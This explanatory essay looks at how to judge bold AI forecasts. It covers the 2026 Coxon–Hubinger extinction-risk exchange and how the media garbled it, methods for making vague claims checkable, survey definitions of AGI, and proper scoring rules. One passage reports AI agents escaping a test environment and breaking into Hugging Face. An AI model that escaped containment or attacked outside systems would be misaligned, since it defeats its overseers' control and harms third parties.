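# Telling bold, well-grounded predictions about AI from alarmist ones

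## What is in dispute when a prediction about AI is called alarmist

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) range from guesses about next year's products to claims that machines will soon outthink humanity or wipe it out. Commentators call the bolder ones "visionary" or "alarmist", usually years before anyone can know the outcome. Alarmism means warning of a harm with more confidence, severity or urgency than the evidence available at the time supports. A visionary forecast is far from the common view of its day but well grounded at the time, whether or not it comes true. Both definitions depend on what people could have known when the claim was new, which is also what the two sides argued about in September 2026, when the chance of human extinction from AI became front-page news.

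### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude. He had worked there, and earlier at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on pretraining, the first large stage in building a language model. The first of the seven posts in his thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people, by way of systems that improve themselves. In the most widely shared sentence, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that those who build the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added his own view: "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

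Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research into making AI systems do what people intend), replied within minutes. He confirmed that he and his colleagues think AI could kill all humans, and gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In a follow-up, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* embeds both men's posts in the original English, and the wording matches.

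Coxon's sentence reports what other people believe and gives a deadline but no number. Hubinger's states his own opinion, with a number and a later deadline of about September 2036. Neither man's posts combine the 10% figure with the 2030 deadline.

Two days later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, rejected the prediction of extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He complained that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the real risks worse, though he defended Coxon against personal attacks. On 18 September, the political scientist John Mueller published *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), which placed the 10% figure at the end of a long series of failed prophecies starting after the First World War. On 21 September, The Irish Times published *If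 AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), an interview with the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who called predictions guesses rather than facts and thought that people's desires influence them.

### How the claim changed in retelling

By the time Véliz answered, reports had combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, producing a forecast neither man had posted. The Irish Times opened with a chance of more than 10 per cent that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030, and credited the whole forecast to one "whistleblower". The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, also combined the two, although the key points just below it kept the two men's statements separate. Even paddo, who quoted Hubinger correctly in the body of the post, shortened his estimate to "over 10% this decade" in the summary.

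Translation moved the deadline the other way. TRT Haber's Turkish article *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla* changed Coxon's "end of the decade" to the end of ten years. The Malayalam headline of Metro Vaartha's *എഐ 10 വർഷത്തിനകം നമ്മെയെല്ലാവരെയും കൊല്ലും"; ഓപ്പൺ എഐ കളിക്കുന്നത് നമ്മുടെ ജീവിതം വച്ചിട്ടെന്ന് ഗവേഷകൻ* also gives ten years, and it changes "could kill" to "will kill".

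Other writers changed the strength of the claim or attributed it to the wrong person. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than" and added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger's posts do not contain. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) opens with a quotation attributed to Coxon that he did not write, "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", and quotes him accurately a few lines later. *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade*, an editorial in the South African newspaper The Citizen, presents the belief as Coxon's own. Some outlets were careful. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* keeps both speakers and both deadlines separate, and EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning* stresses that the 10% is Hubinger's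 personal estimate and not a prediction by Anthropic.

The Citizen was not far wrong about Coxon, who does hold an urgent view of his own. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* collects remarks from his later interviews. He told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, and told the Wall Street Journal that the situation might already be "out of control" by the end of 2027. In an interview with WIRED, he said a catastrophe is possible within a few years if alignment fails. But losing control of AI systems is a different event from extinction, and he gave no probability in any of these remarks.

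If we assume, for illustration, that the risk is the same every year, the merged version more than doubles the lower bound Hubinger gave. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, or about 4.4% by the end of 2030, whereas a 10% chance by the end of 2030 implies about 22% over ten years. If he expects the danger to come from systems that do not yet exist, more of his risk probably falls late in the decade, which makes the distortion larger. His own wording is also imprecise, since "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%.

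### The terms of the argument

A forecast states what will happen, by when and with what probability, so the outcome can count for or against it. Hubinger's sentence is a forecast, though a loose one. A warning states that a harm is possible or likely, so that someone will act to prevent it. Unlike a forecaster, who wants to be right, someone giving a warning would often be delighted to be wrong. Coxon's thread is a warning, and it ends by appealing to researchers at the AI companies to call for different conditions.

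The horizon is the time between making a forecast and its deadline, roughly four years in Coxon's sentence and ten in Hubinger's. Resolution criteria are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the forecast came true. Neither man offered any, which is normal for a post on X, but without them it is unclear whether AI would have "killed all humans" if a small group used it to design a virus that killed everyone. The answer would matter a good deal to Franzen (2026), who in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* fears people who use AI to hurt others much more than AI acting on its own. Hubinger's follow-up suggests that he meant a disaster caused by AI acting on its own, but it is unclear whether one caused by people using AI would also count.

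Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. Human extinction can't happen repeatedly, so nobody can check a person's calibration on it, only their record on shorter-term and more ordinary questions.

A base rate is how often a given kind of claim has turned out true, or a given kind of event has happened. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate that rate. If an auditor found sixty comparable warnings and three had come true, the base rate would be 5%. Deciding which warnings are comparable is harder than the arithmetic. Coxon's thread, for example, fits in two classes, because it is both an employee's warning about the product he builds and a prophecy of the end of civilisation.

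### Three charges in one word

A critic who calls a warning alarmist may mean that the stated probability is too high, that the harm is overstated, or that the action demanded is out of proportion. A critic can make one of these charges without the others, as several did in September.

Mueller's case is mostly about probability. He cites the British prime minister who expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who in 1979 saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Issues & Insights makes the same kind of argument, using Paul Ehrlich's predictions of famine and Jimmy Carter's prediction that oil reserves would run out. These failures show that eminent people can be confidently wrong about doom, but they do not establish a base rate, because both writers chose failed predictions and neither counted the warnings that came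 true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) also lists past technological apocalypses and suggests that a common social pattern may lie behind them, but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. That seems right, because a poor record for a class of predictions is a reason to start from a low probability, which the details of a particular case can then raise or lower.

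The charge that a prediction is improbable can also be about timing. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus, who thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do "anytime soon" but still found his account of the two companies plausible and disconcerting. Talking Points Memo goes further and objects to giving any probability at all, arguing that nobody has a framework for assigning one. Véliz takes a similar view. She compares nine "expert forecasters", who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200, with a study of superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and other experts, which produced a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. She argues that so large a difference means "we are clueless". Part of the difference comes from the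 questions, since a longer deadline and a lesser harm both raise the first figure, but they can hardly explain all of an eighty-fold gap.

Critics who use this argument tend not to mention that it also undermines low estimates. If no one has any basis for a probability, then 10% and 0.1% are both unsupported, and the critic can't call the higher figure too high. Yet Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgement about probability.

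A separate charge is that a prediction overstates the harm. Someone can expect AI to do serious damage but deny that the damage could reach extinction. Marcus is the clearest example. On 5 October, less than a month after telling readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, he warned that AI would cost lives. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that he called self-regulation and the White House's safety framework insufficient. Talking Points Memo argues that most people in the industry who predict doom know very little about the fields from which they imagine the extinction event will come. Expertise in training language models does not make anyone an expert on pandemics or power grids. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander later debated an earlier step in the argument, whether AI will keep getting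 more intelligent. Pinker denied that intelligence is a quantity of power that can be extrapolated upwards without limit. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that successive models have plainly become more intelligent and that at some point they will surpass people.

People who largely agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but his own proposal for pacing AI development excluded a halt to training, as paddo points out. The Citizen set aside the word "alarmist" and demanded that governments rein in the technology immediately. Véliz worries that frightened people become paralysed, or hand power to those who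 promise safety but do not deserve that power. One can share her worry even if the 10% figure is correct.

### Good grounds and good outcomes

People arguing about alarmism often confuse whether a prediction had good grounds with whether it came true. Four invented cases, each about a dam and a one-year deadline, illustrate the difference.

| | The dam fails within the year | The dam holds |
|---|---|---|
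| Good grounds | An engineer measures a widening crack, compares it with similar dams and gives a 60% chance of failure. The dam fails. | A second engineer finds the same crack in another dam and also gives 60%. The dam holds. |
| Poor grounds | A villager dreams of a flood and announces that the dam is certain to fail. It fails. | A villager in the next valley has the same dream and makes the same announcement. The dam holds. |

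By definition, both villagers were alarmist, including the one whose dam failed, and neither engineer was. If the other engineers in the district thought the dams were safe, these two engineers both made visionary forecasts, including the one whose dam held. People ordinarily speak of such cases differently, praising the villager who was right by luck and mocking the engineer whose dam held.

The table has no place for a case in which an operator hears the warning and lowers the water, and the dam holds because of it. That warning is not a false alarm, since a false alarm warns of a harm that was not going to happen anyway. This is a problem for Mueller's essay. He offers the absence of nuclear war as evidence against the people who predicted it, but he also quotes with approval a New York Times editorial saying that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If restraint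 prevented nuclear war, some of the warnings may have helped to produce that restraint.

In *AI #194*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that an uneventful 2027 would not discredit people who had given upheaval that year a real chance. He compares them to Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility. This reasoning applies to anyone who sincerely stated a probability beforehand, but not to someone who claimed certainty. Mueller's jibe that the alarmists can later claim to have been 90% right is a fair complaint, because a single 10% forecast is hard to test.

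### Which evidence bears on which charge

Much of the argument in September was about the speakers. Marcus objected to falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, saw the warnings as serving the industry's own interests. In October thezvi complained that attacks on anyone connected with AI safety had become the main reply to the warnings. A speaker's motives and position affect how far to trust his testimony, so they matter most for the part of Coxon's thread that reports what people inside the companies believe. That report is well supported. Hubinger confirmed it, and so did another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, whose reply in a personal capacity appears in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*. But their confirmation doesn't show that the belief is true, and paddo calls Hubinger's figure "a belief,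 not a measurement".

Audits of old forecasts and warnings can supply base rates for estimating the probability itself, provided the auditor fixes the reference class before looking at the results. Tournaments and surveys show how well calibrated various groups have been and how far informed people disagree today. Statements about AI whose deadlines have passed are more directly relevant, because they often come from the same people and companies that now talk about extinction.

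Past failures help less in judging the size of the harm. That requires an account of how an AI system running on a computer would kill a population, and evidence of what present systems do that nobody intended. One example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Coxon called that attack a warning shot. It is decent evidence that agents can exceed their instructions and do damage, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which Coxon says would take far more intelligent systems.

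Whether a temporary ban is out of proportion depends on all of this, and on what people would give up under it, who would obey it and how much risk it would remove. That question would remain open even if a critic showed that the figure should be 1% rather than 10%.

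## What "smarter than humanity" could mean, and how to make it checkable

Evan Hubinger's forecast is loose, but it is about an event, the death of every human being. Many of the boldest predictions about AI are comparisons instead. Elon Musk, for instance, has more than once given a year by which AI will be smarter than all humans combined. No one can judge whether such a prediction is visionary or alarmist without knowing what would make it true, and "smarter than all humans combined" could mean several largely unrelated things.

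### Ways of being smarter than everyone

What "smarter than all of humanity combined" means depends heavily on how people's abilities are combined. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. He won, but hardly anyone would say he was smarter than all of them combined, because a vote uses only a little of what the voters know. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, compares a superintelligence with the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve if it could recruit from the whole population, whether through its best member or through a team of ideal size.

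The word "smarter" is equally unclear. The table gives five possible meanings, each with an observation that would settle whether AI had met it. The last comes from Genewein and colleagues, who call it the "human obsolescence" definition.

| Reading | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| AI beats the best person at every mental task | Contests with the leading human in each field, on an agreed list of tasks. A single loss refutes the claim. |
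| AI produces more research than all scientists together | Judges who do not know the origin of each result compare the value of a year's work from both sides. |
| AI does more computation than all human brains | An inventory of the world's AI chips and an agreed figure for one brain. |
| AI wins when humanity's institutions compete with it | A real contest, over markets or territory for example, in which governments and companies try to stop the system and fail. |
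| People have nothing left to add | The system does as well alone as it does with a large group of human helpers. |

One system could pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a research model running as millions of copies in a data centre in 2030 might find more useful drugs and prove more important theorems in a single year than all the world's scientists. That would make the research reading true, but the claim about every mental task would still be false if the best human novelists wrote better novels. And if the system's owner could switch it off, it would not be winning a contest with human institutions. A less intelligent system that had gained control of a country's power stations might do better in that contest, because victory depends on access as well as intelligence. Genewein and colleagues think real systems may well have uneven abilities like this.

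Counting computation seems the most objective approach because it produces a number. Suppose a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a common guess that could be a hundred times too high or too low. Eight billion brains would then perform 8 × 10^24. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies computing power per dollar by about 1.5 a year and that investment grows about 2.5-fold, so total computing power grows about 3.75-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold error about the brain moves the date when AI reaches humanity's total by about three and a half years in either direction, which is a fairly small error for this subject. But the total doesn't measure what the chips accomplish, and nobody would call them smarter than humanity if they only generated advertisements.

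Research output is closer to what people usually mean by "smarter than humanity", but it is hard to measure. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from an OpenAI system. Counting papers would put that batch ahead of most mathematics departments, regardless of the manuscripts' quality. The unaided human baseline is also disappearing, since scientists now use AI themselves. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that needs at most a tenth of the time. This fixes the human baseline, but the definition could not settle a bet because nobody can run the comparison, though it is reasonable as the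 informal description they intend.

A mathematical definition doesn't remove the problem. The same report takes its idea of intelligence from a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of its authors, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such tasks μ, V is the reward that the agent can expect on a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so that simple tasks count for more. The definition is exact. But there are infinitely many tasks and no general method for finding the shortest program, so nobody could ever work out the score of an AI system, or of humanity.

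### The clairvoyant and the extracted claim

Decision analysts use a thought experiment called the clairvoyance test to catch vague claims. Imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but cannot read the speaker's mind. A claim passes if she could say whether it came true without asking what the speaker meant. "Smarter than all humans combined" fails because she would know every theorem the AI proved and every novel it wrote, but would still have to ask which of them mattered.

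Carlini (2024) complains in *You should forecast the future of AI* that people with confident opinions about AI tend to choose claims of this sort. They say AIs will be "as smart as PhDs", but not that an AI system will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley, because someone could refute the claim about the exam. The clairvoyant might still ask which department sets the exam and whether the system may look things up. Carlini answers the second question for his own list of about thirty forecasts by letting a system use the internet or write programs, as long as it gets no human input.

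A reader usually can't make an author restate a vague claim. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, propose extracting the part that observation could prove wrong. If a claim is already checkable, they leave it alone. Their example is Ray Kurzweil's prediction that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The clairvoyant would also want to know how long the conversation lasts. If a claim is only partly checkable, like Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040, they read the author closely to learn what would count and, more importantly, what wouldn't. If a claim looks purely philosophical, they ask which observations it makes more or less likely. They also look for unstated assumptions, and stop when most of the people who disagree accept that those assumptions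 are the source of their disagreement.

Extracting a checkable claim from an argument often shows that the argument establishes less than it seemed to. Bruce Edmonds argued that no intelligence can do better than average in every circumstance. Armstrong and Sotala point out that this limit, which seems to rule out AI, does not prevent a program from beating every human in every situation that a human will ever meet.

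Armstrong and Sotala warn against using the procedure to weaken or strengthen an argument that one likes or dislikes. They cite Schopenhauer's list of debating tricks, which begins with stretching an opponent's claim and shrinking one's own. One of their own examples comes close to breaking their rule. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself. They replace his argument with the prediction that self-reference will be an issue for advanced AI and that programmers will have to deal with it. Their version is more likely to be true, as they say, but it is hardly the claim Lucas was defending.

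A friendly reader could weaken "smarter than all humans combined" to "AI knows more facts than any group of people", which is arguably true already. A hostile reader could strengthen it to "no group of people beats AI at anything", which a single counterexample would refute. A fair version keeps the plain meaning of the words, so it compares AI with all people combined, not just the best individual, and measures intelligence rather than the number of chips. Of the remaining measures, research output seems best because people could check it without waiting to lose a contest with a machine. A checkable version might be "By the end of 2030, a panel that does not know who produced what will judge that AI systems working without human help produced more valuable research that year than everyone else did." If the speaker rejects this version, he has to say what he meant.

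Someone could keep adding detail about who picks the panel and how it weighs a vaccine against a theorem. Armstrong and Sotala warn that an analyst who never stops ends up with a "hundred page mess of over-detailed special cases".

### The definitions behind the published dates

The dates that newspapers quote for human-level AI come from very different questions. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have published at leading AI venues about two milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. AI Impacts collected answers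 for its newest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defines as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute uses professionals' 2025 performance as the baseline, so that the target does not move as people improve with the help of AI. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, runs two AGI questions, each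 with a fixed set of tests.

| Question | What has to happen | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes several tests, including SAT mathematics and an Atari game | August 2028 (as of July 2026) |
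| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and the assembly of a model car | October 2032 (as of July 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Most LEAP panelists agree that a system meets the institute's criteria | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

The LEAP question describes an easier target than AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence, yet its date is later. It excludes physical work and allows a fivefold cost, whereas the AI Impacts definition includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The two groups of respondents must therefore also differ in what they expect. The date in the last row assumes that the panel will agree before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance that it agrees by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

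AI Impacts' two questions come from the same survey, so they isolate the effect of wording better. In 2023 the date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, and the date for full automation was 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022, and 56 years in the newest round. This is very odd, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The answers are much closer at lower probabilities. In 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

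AI Impacts put most questions to random subsets of its respondents. The 2047 date rests on 1,714 answers and the 2116 date on 774, so the gap between the dates does not show that individuals contradicted themselves. But random subsets of one sample should hold much the same views, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ so much. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about specific, difficult jobs may have led them to give later dates. The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks. In a preprint with the same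 title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have estimated when firms would adopt the machines.

Even the form of the answer affects the forecast. Respondents who named a year for each of several probabilities gave high-level machine intelligence even odds of arriving within 17 years, while for those who gave a probability for each of several years, the figure was 34 years. A journalist could accurately report the 2023 survey with a headline saying that experts expect machines to outdo people by 2047, or that they don't expect this to happen this century.

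### When exact wording still fails

A claim can be clear enough for a clairvoyant to judge and still leave everyone else unable to settle it. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet Steven Pinker $400 through Long Bets, a website for public wagers. Rees would win if "bioterror or bioerror" caused a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The terms even specified that the casualty count would be the highest figure from several named health authorities, ideally including victims who needed hospital treatment.

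COVID-19 then caused far more than a million casualties within the period, but its origin is disputed. Rees has a strong claim to the money if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker wins if it passed to people from an animal with no researcher involved. The clairvoyant would know which happened, but everyone else has to argue from incomplete evidence. The online magazine UnHerd reported after the deadline that the bet was still unsettled. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to have to pay and thought this would be the wrong result. Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID* credits the wager with foreseeing the pandemic, and quotes Rees's recollection that some better-informed colleagues had thought a catastrophe even more likely than he did. The two men could have avoided some of this dispute by agreeing on a standard of proof for the cause, and on what to do if nobody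 could meet it.

A prediction about an AI's test score needs to specify the harness, the software that connects the model to the task. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model using different harnesses. The foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems have to find their way through unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing models. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the information the model keeps in view. Someone who had predicted in the spring that an AI would score 90% by the autumn would have been right with one harness and wrong with the other.

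### Exact questions about the wrong thing

Critics of this precision object that it replaces what people care about with whatever is easy to check. Passing the Berkeley exam does not make an AI as smart as a PhD, who also has to find problems that nobody has set. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, even though Astra scored 99.9% on the foundation's own test. People who worry about AI want to know when it might escape control or put half the workforce out of a job, and they have to guess how a benchmark score relates to either. An exact threshold can also depend on something trivial. AI Impacts had to tell respondents to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, because a few such tasks could otherwise keep AI from ever meeting a threshold of "every task".

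The objection holds for any single proxy, which is a reason to ask several questions about the same fear. But it does little to justify vague claims, because someone who makes a vague claim can take credit for whichever interpretation comes true.

Forecasters can keep the broader question and still get an answer by predicting what a panel of judges will decide. When the time comes, the panelists use their common sense, and they might recognize that a high score came from a clever harness. Such a forecast passes the clairvoyance test because a clairvoyant would only have to count the panel's votes.

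The drawback is that the forecast is now partly about the judges. If panelists come to use "AGI" more loosely, the date moves even though the machines haven't changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's own definition has already shifted. A footnote in its account of the 2026 survey describes the milestone as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is harder than the 90th percentile, and it drops the limit on cost.

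Forecasts about what judges will say are also easy to misreport. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the experts' average answer was 23%. According to a reader's comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a plain probability and changed the wording after criticism. The difference is large, because someone who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario sees almost no chance that most of them will.

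## Scoring forecasts with loose deadlines and stated probabilities

Even when a forecast has clear resolution criteria, readers can't score it meaningfully unless the forecaster says how confident he is. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that past long-range forecasters rarely stated their confidence. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if he gave each of them a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if he gave each of them 90%. Many public predictions about AI also lack a firm deadline. When a deadline or probability is missing, a reader can often assume a range of plausible values and work out how much a few uneventful years should count against the forecaster.

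### Why honest probabilities score best

The best-known score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. In its usual modern form, the Brier score of a single forecast is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's own formula also counts the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) notes that tournaments use the doubled version, so published scores are not always comparable. All the scores below use the single version.

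The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is

−ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

A lower score is again better. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. By her own lights, her expected Brier score is

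q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she states what she believes. If she believes 10%, she expects a score of 0.09 for saying so, 0.10 for saying 0%, and 0.25 for saying 50%. The logarithmic score has the same property. Her expected score is then −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), whose slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call such scores strictly proper.

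Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the plain gap between p and y, our forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.18 for an honest 10% and only 0.10 for claiming that the event was impossible. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated five forecasters who predicted when each of 10,000 products would fail. One forecaster had the most information and used it correctly, while another had the same information but consistently predicted failures too early. Two proper scores ranked the first forecaster best, but in this example an improper score ranked the second, pessimistic forecaster best.

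Proper scores can also disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. Suppose a kind of disaster happens 5% of the time, and one forecaster always gives it 10% while another always gives it 1%. The second gets a slightly better Brier score (0.049 against 0.050, where lower is better), but the first gets a better logarithmic score (0.22 against 0.24). The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced confidence much more heavily, and the penalty is infinite if someone says 0% and the event happens. It seems the better choice for catastrophes, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters greatly to anyone planning precautions but barely affects the Brier score.

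A score means little without something to compare it with. Someone who had given human extinction a 10% chance in each of the last fifty years would have a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent, but someone who had said 1% would have 0.0001. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, regard scores as directly comparable only if the forecasters faced exactly the same situations. When they did not, each forecaster's score can be compared with the score from always predicting the base rate. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten days. Saying 30% every day would have scored 0.21, and the actual forecasts scored about 0.10, so the forecaster knew more than how often it rains.

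### What "likely" means to different readers

Most public predictions use words such as "probably" or "possibly" instead of a number. Muehlhauser warns that such words can mean hugely different degrees of confidence. American intelligence officers discovered this in 1951, after the CIA's estimators wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the estimators, tells the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This alarmed the official, who had thought it meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

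Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant about 75% and "almost certain" about 93%. Later tests showed that ordinary usage is far from any such scale. In one test, described in Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), 23 NATO officers read sentences that differed only in the expression of probability and gave a percentage for each. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about other expressions. In *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed about 1,700 people online on the probabilities they attach to 23 words and phrases. For "real possibility", most answers lay between about 20% and 80%, the same range Kent had found among professionals.

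Readers often misread probability words even when a published key defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines "likely" as more than 66%, "very likely" as more than 90% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities they thought were intended in sentences from an IPCC report. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, so they took "very likely" to mean less probable than intended and "very unlikely" to mean more probable. Printing the numerical range next to the word worked better than giving readers the key separately. In 2014 Budescu and other colleagues reported the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries.

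An expert who calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" and means 5% may leave readers thinking of 20%, and they may then accuse her of alarmism. To score a phrase fairly, a critic should try both ends of the range of probabilities it could mean. If someone called a disaster "a real possibility" and it didn't happen, the Brier score is 0.04 if the phrase meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%. Because the same words could be a decent forecast or a poor one, the critic can't judge the speaker from the phrase alone.

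### Turning a loose deadline into a curve

A full forecast for an event that could happen at any time is a cumulative probability curve, which gives the chance that the event will have happened by each future date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* describes such a curve from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the most likely year, and a headline could truthfully say so, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. The curve reaches 50% in 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

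Forethought thinks most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". People who collect old predictions face a related choice of whether to record a phrase like "in five to ten years" as its midpoint or its end.

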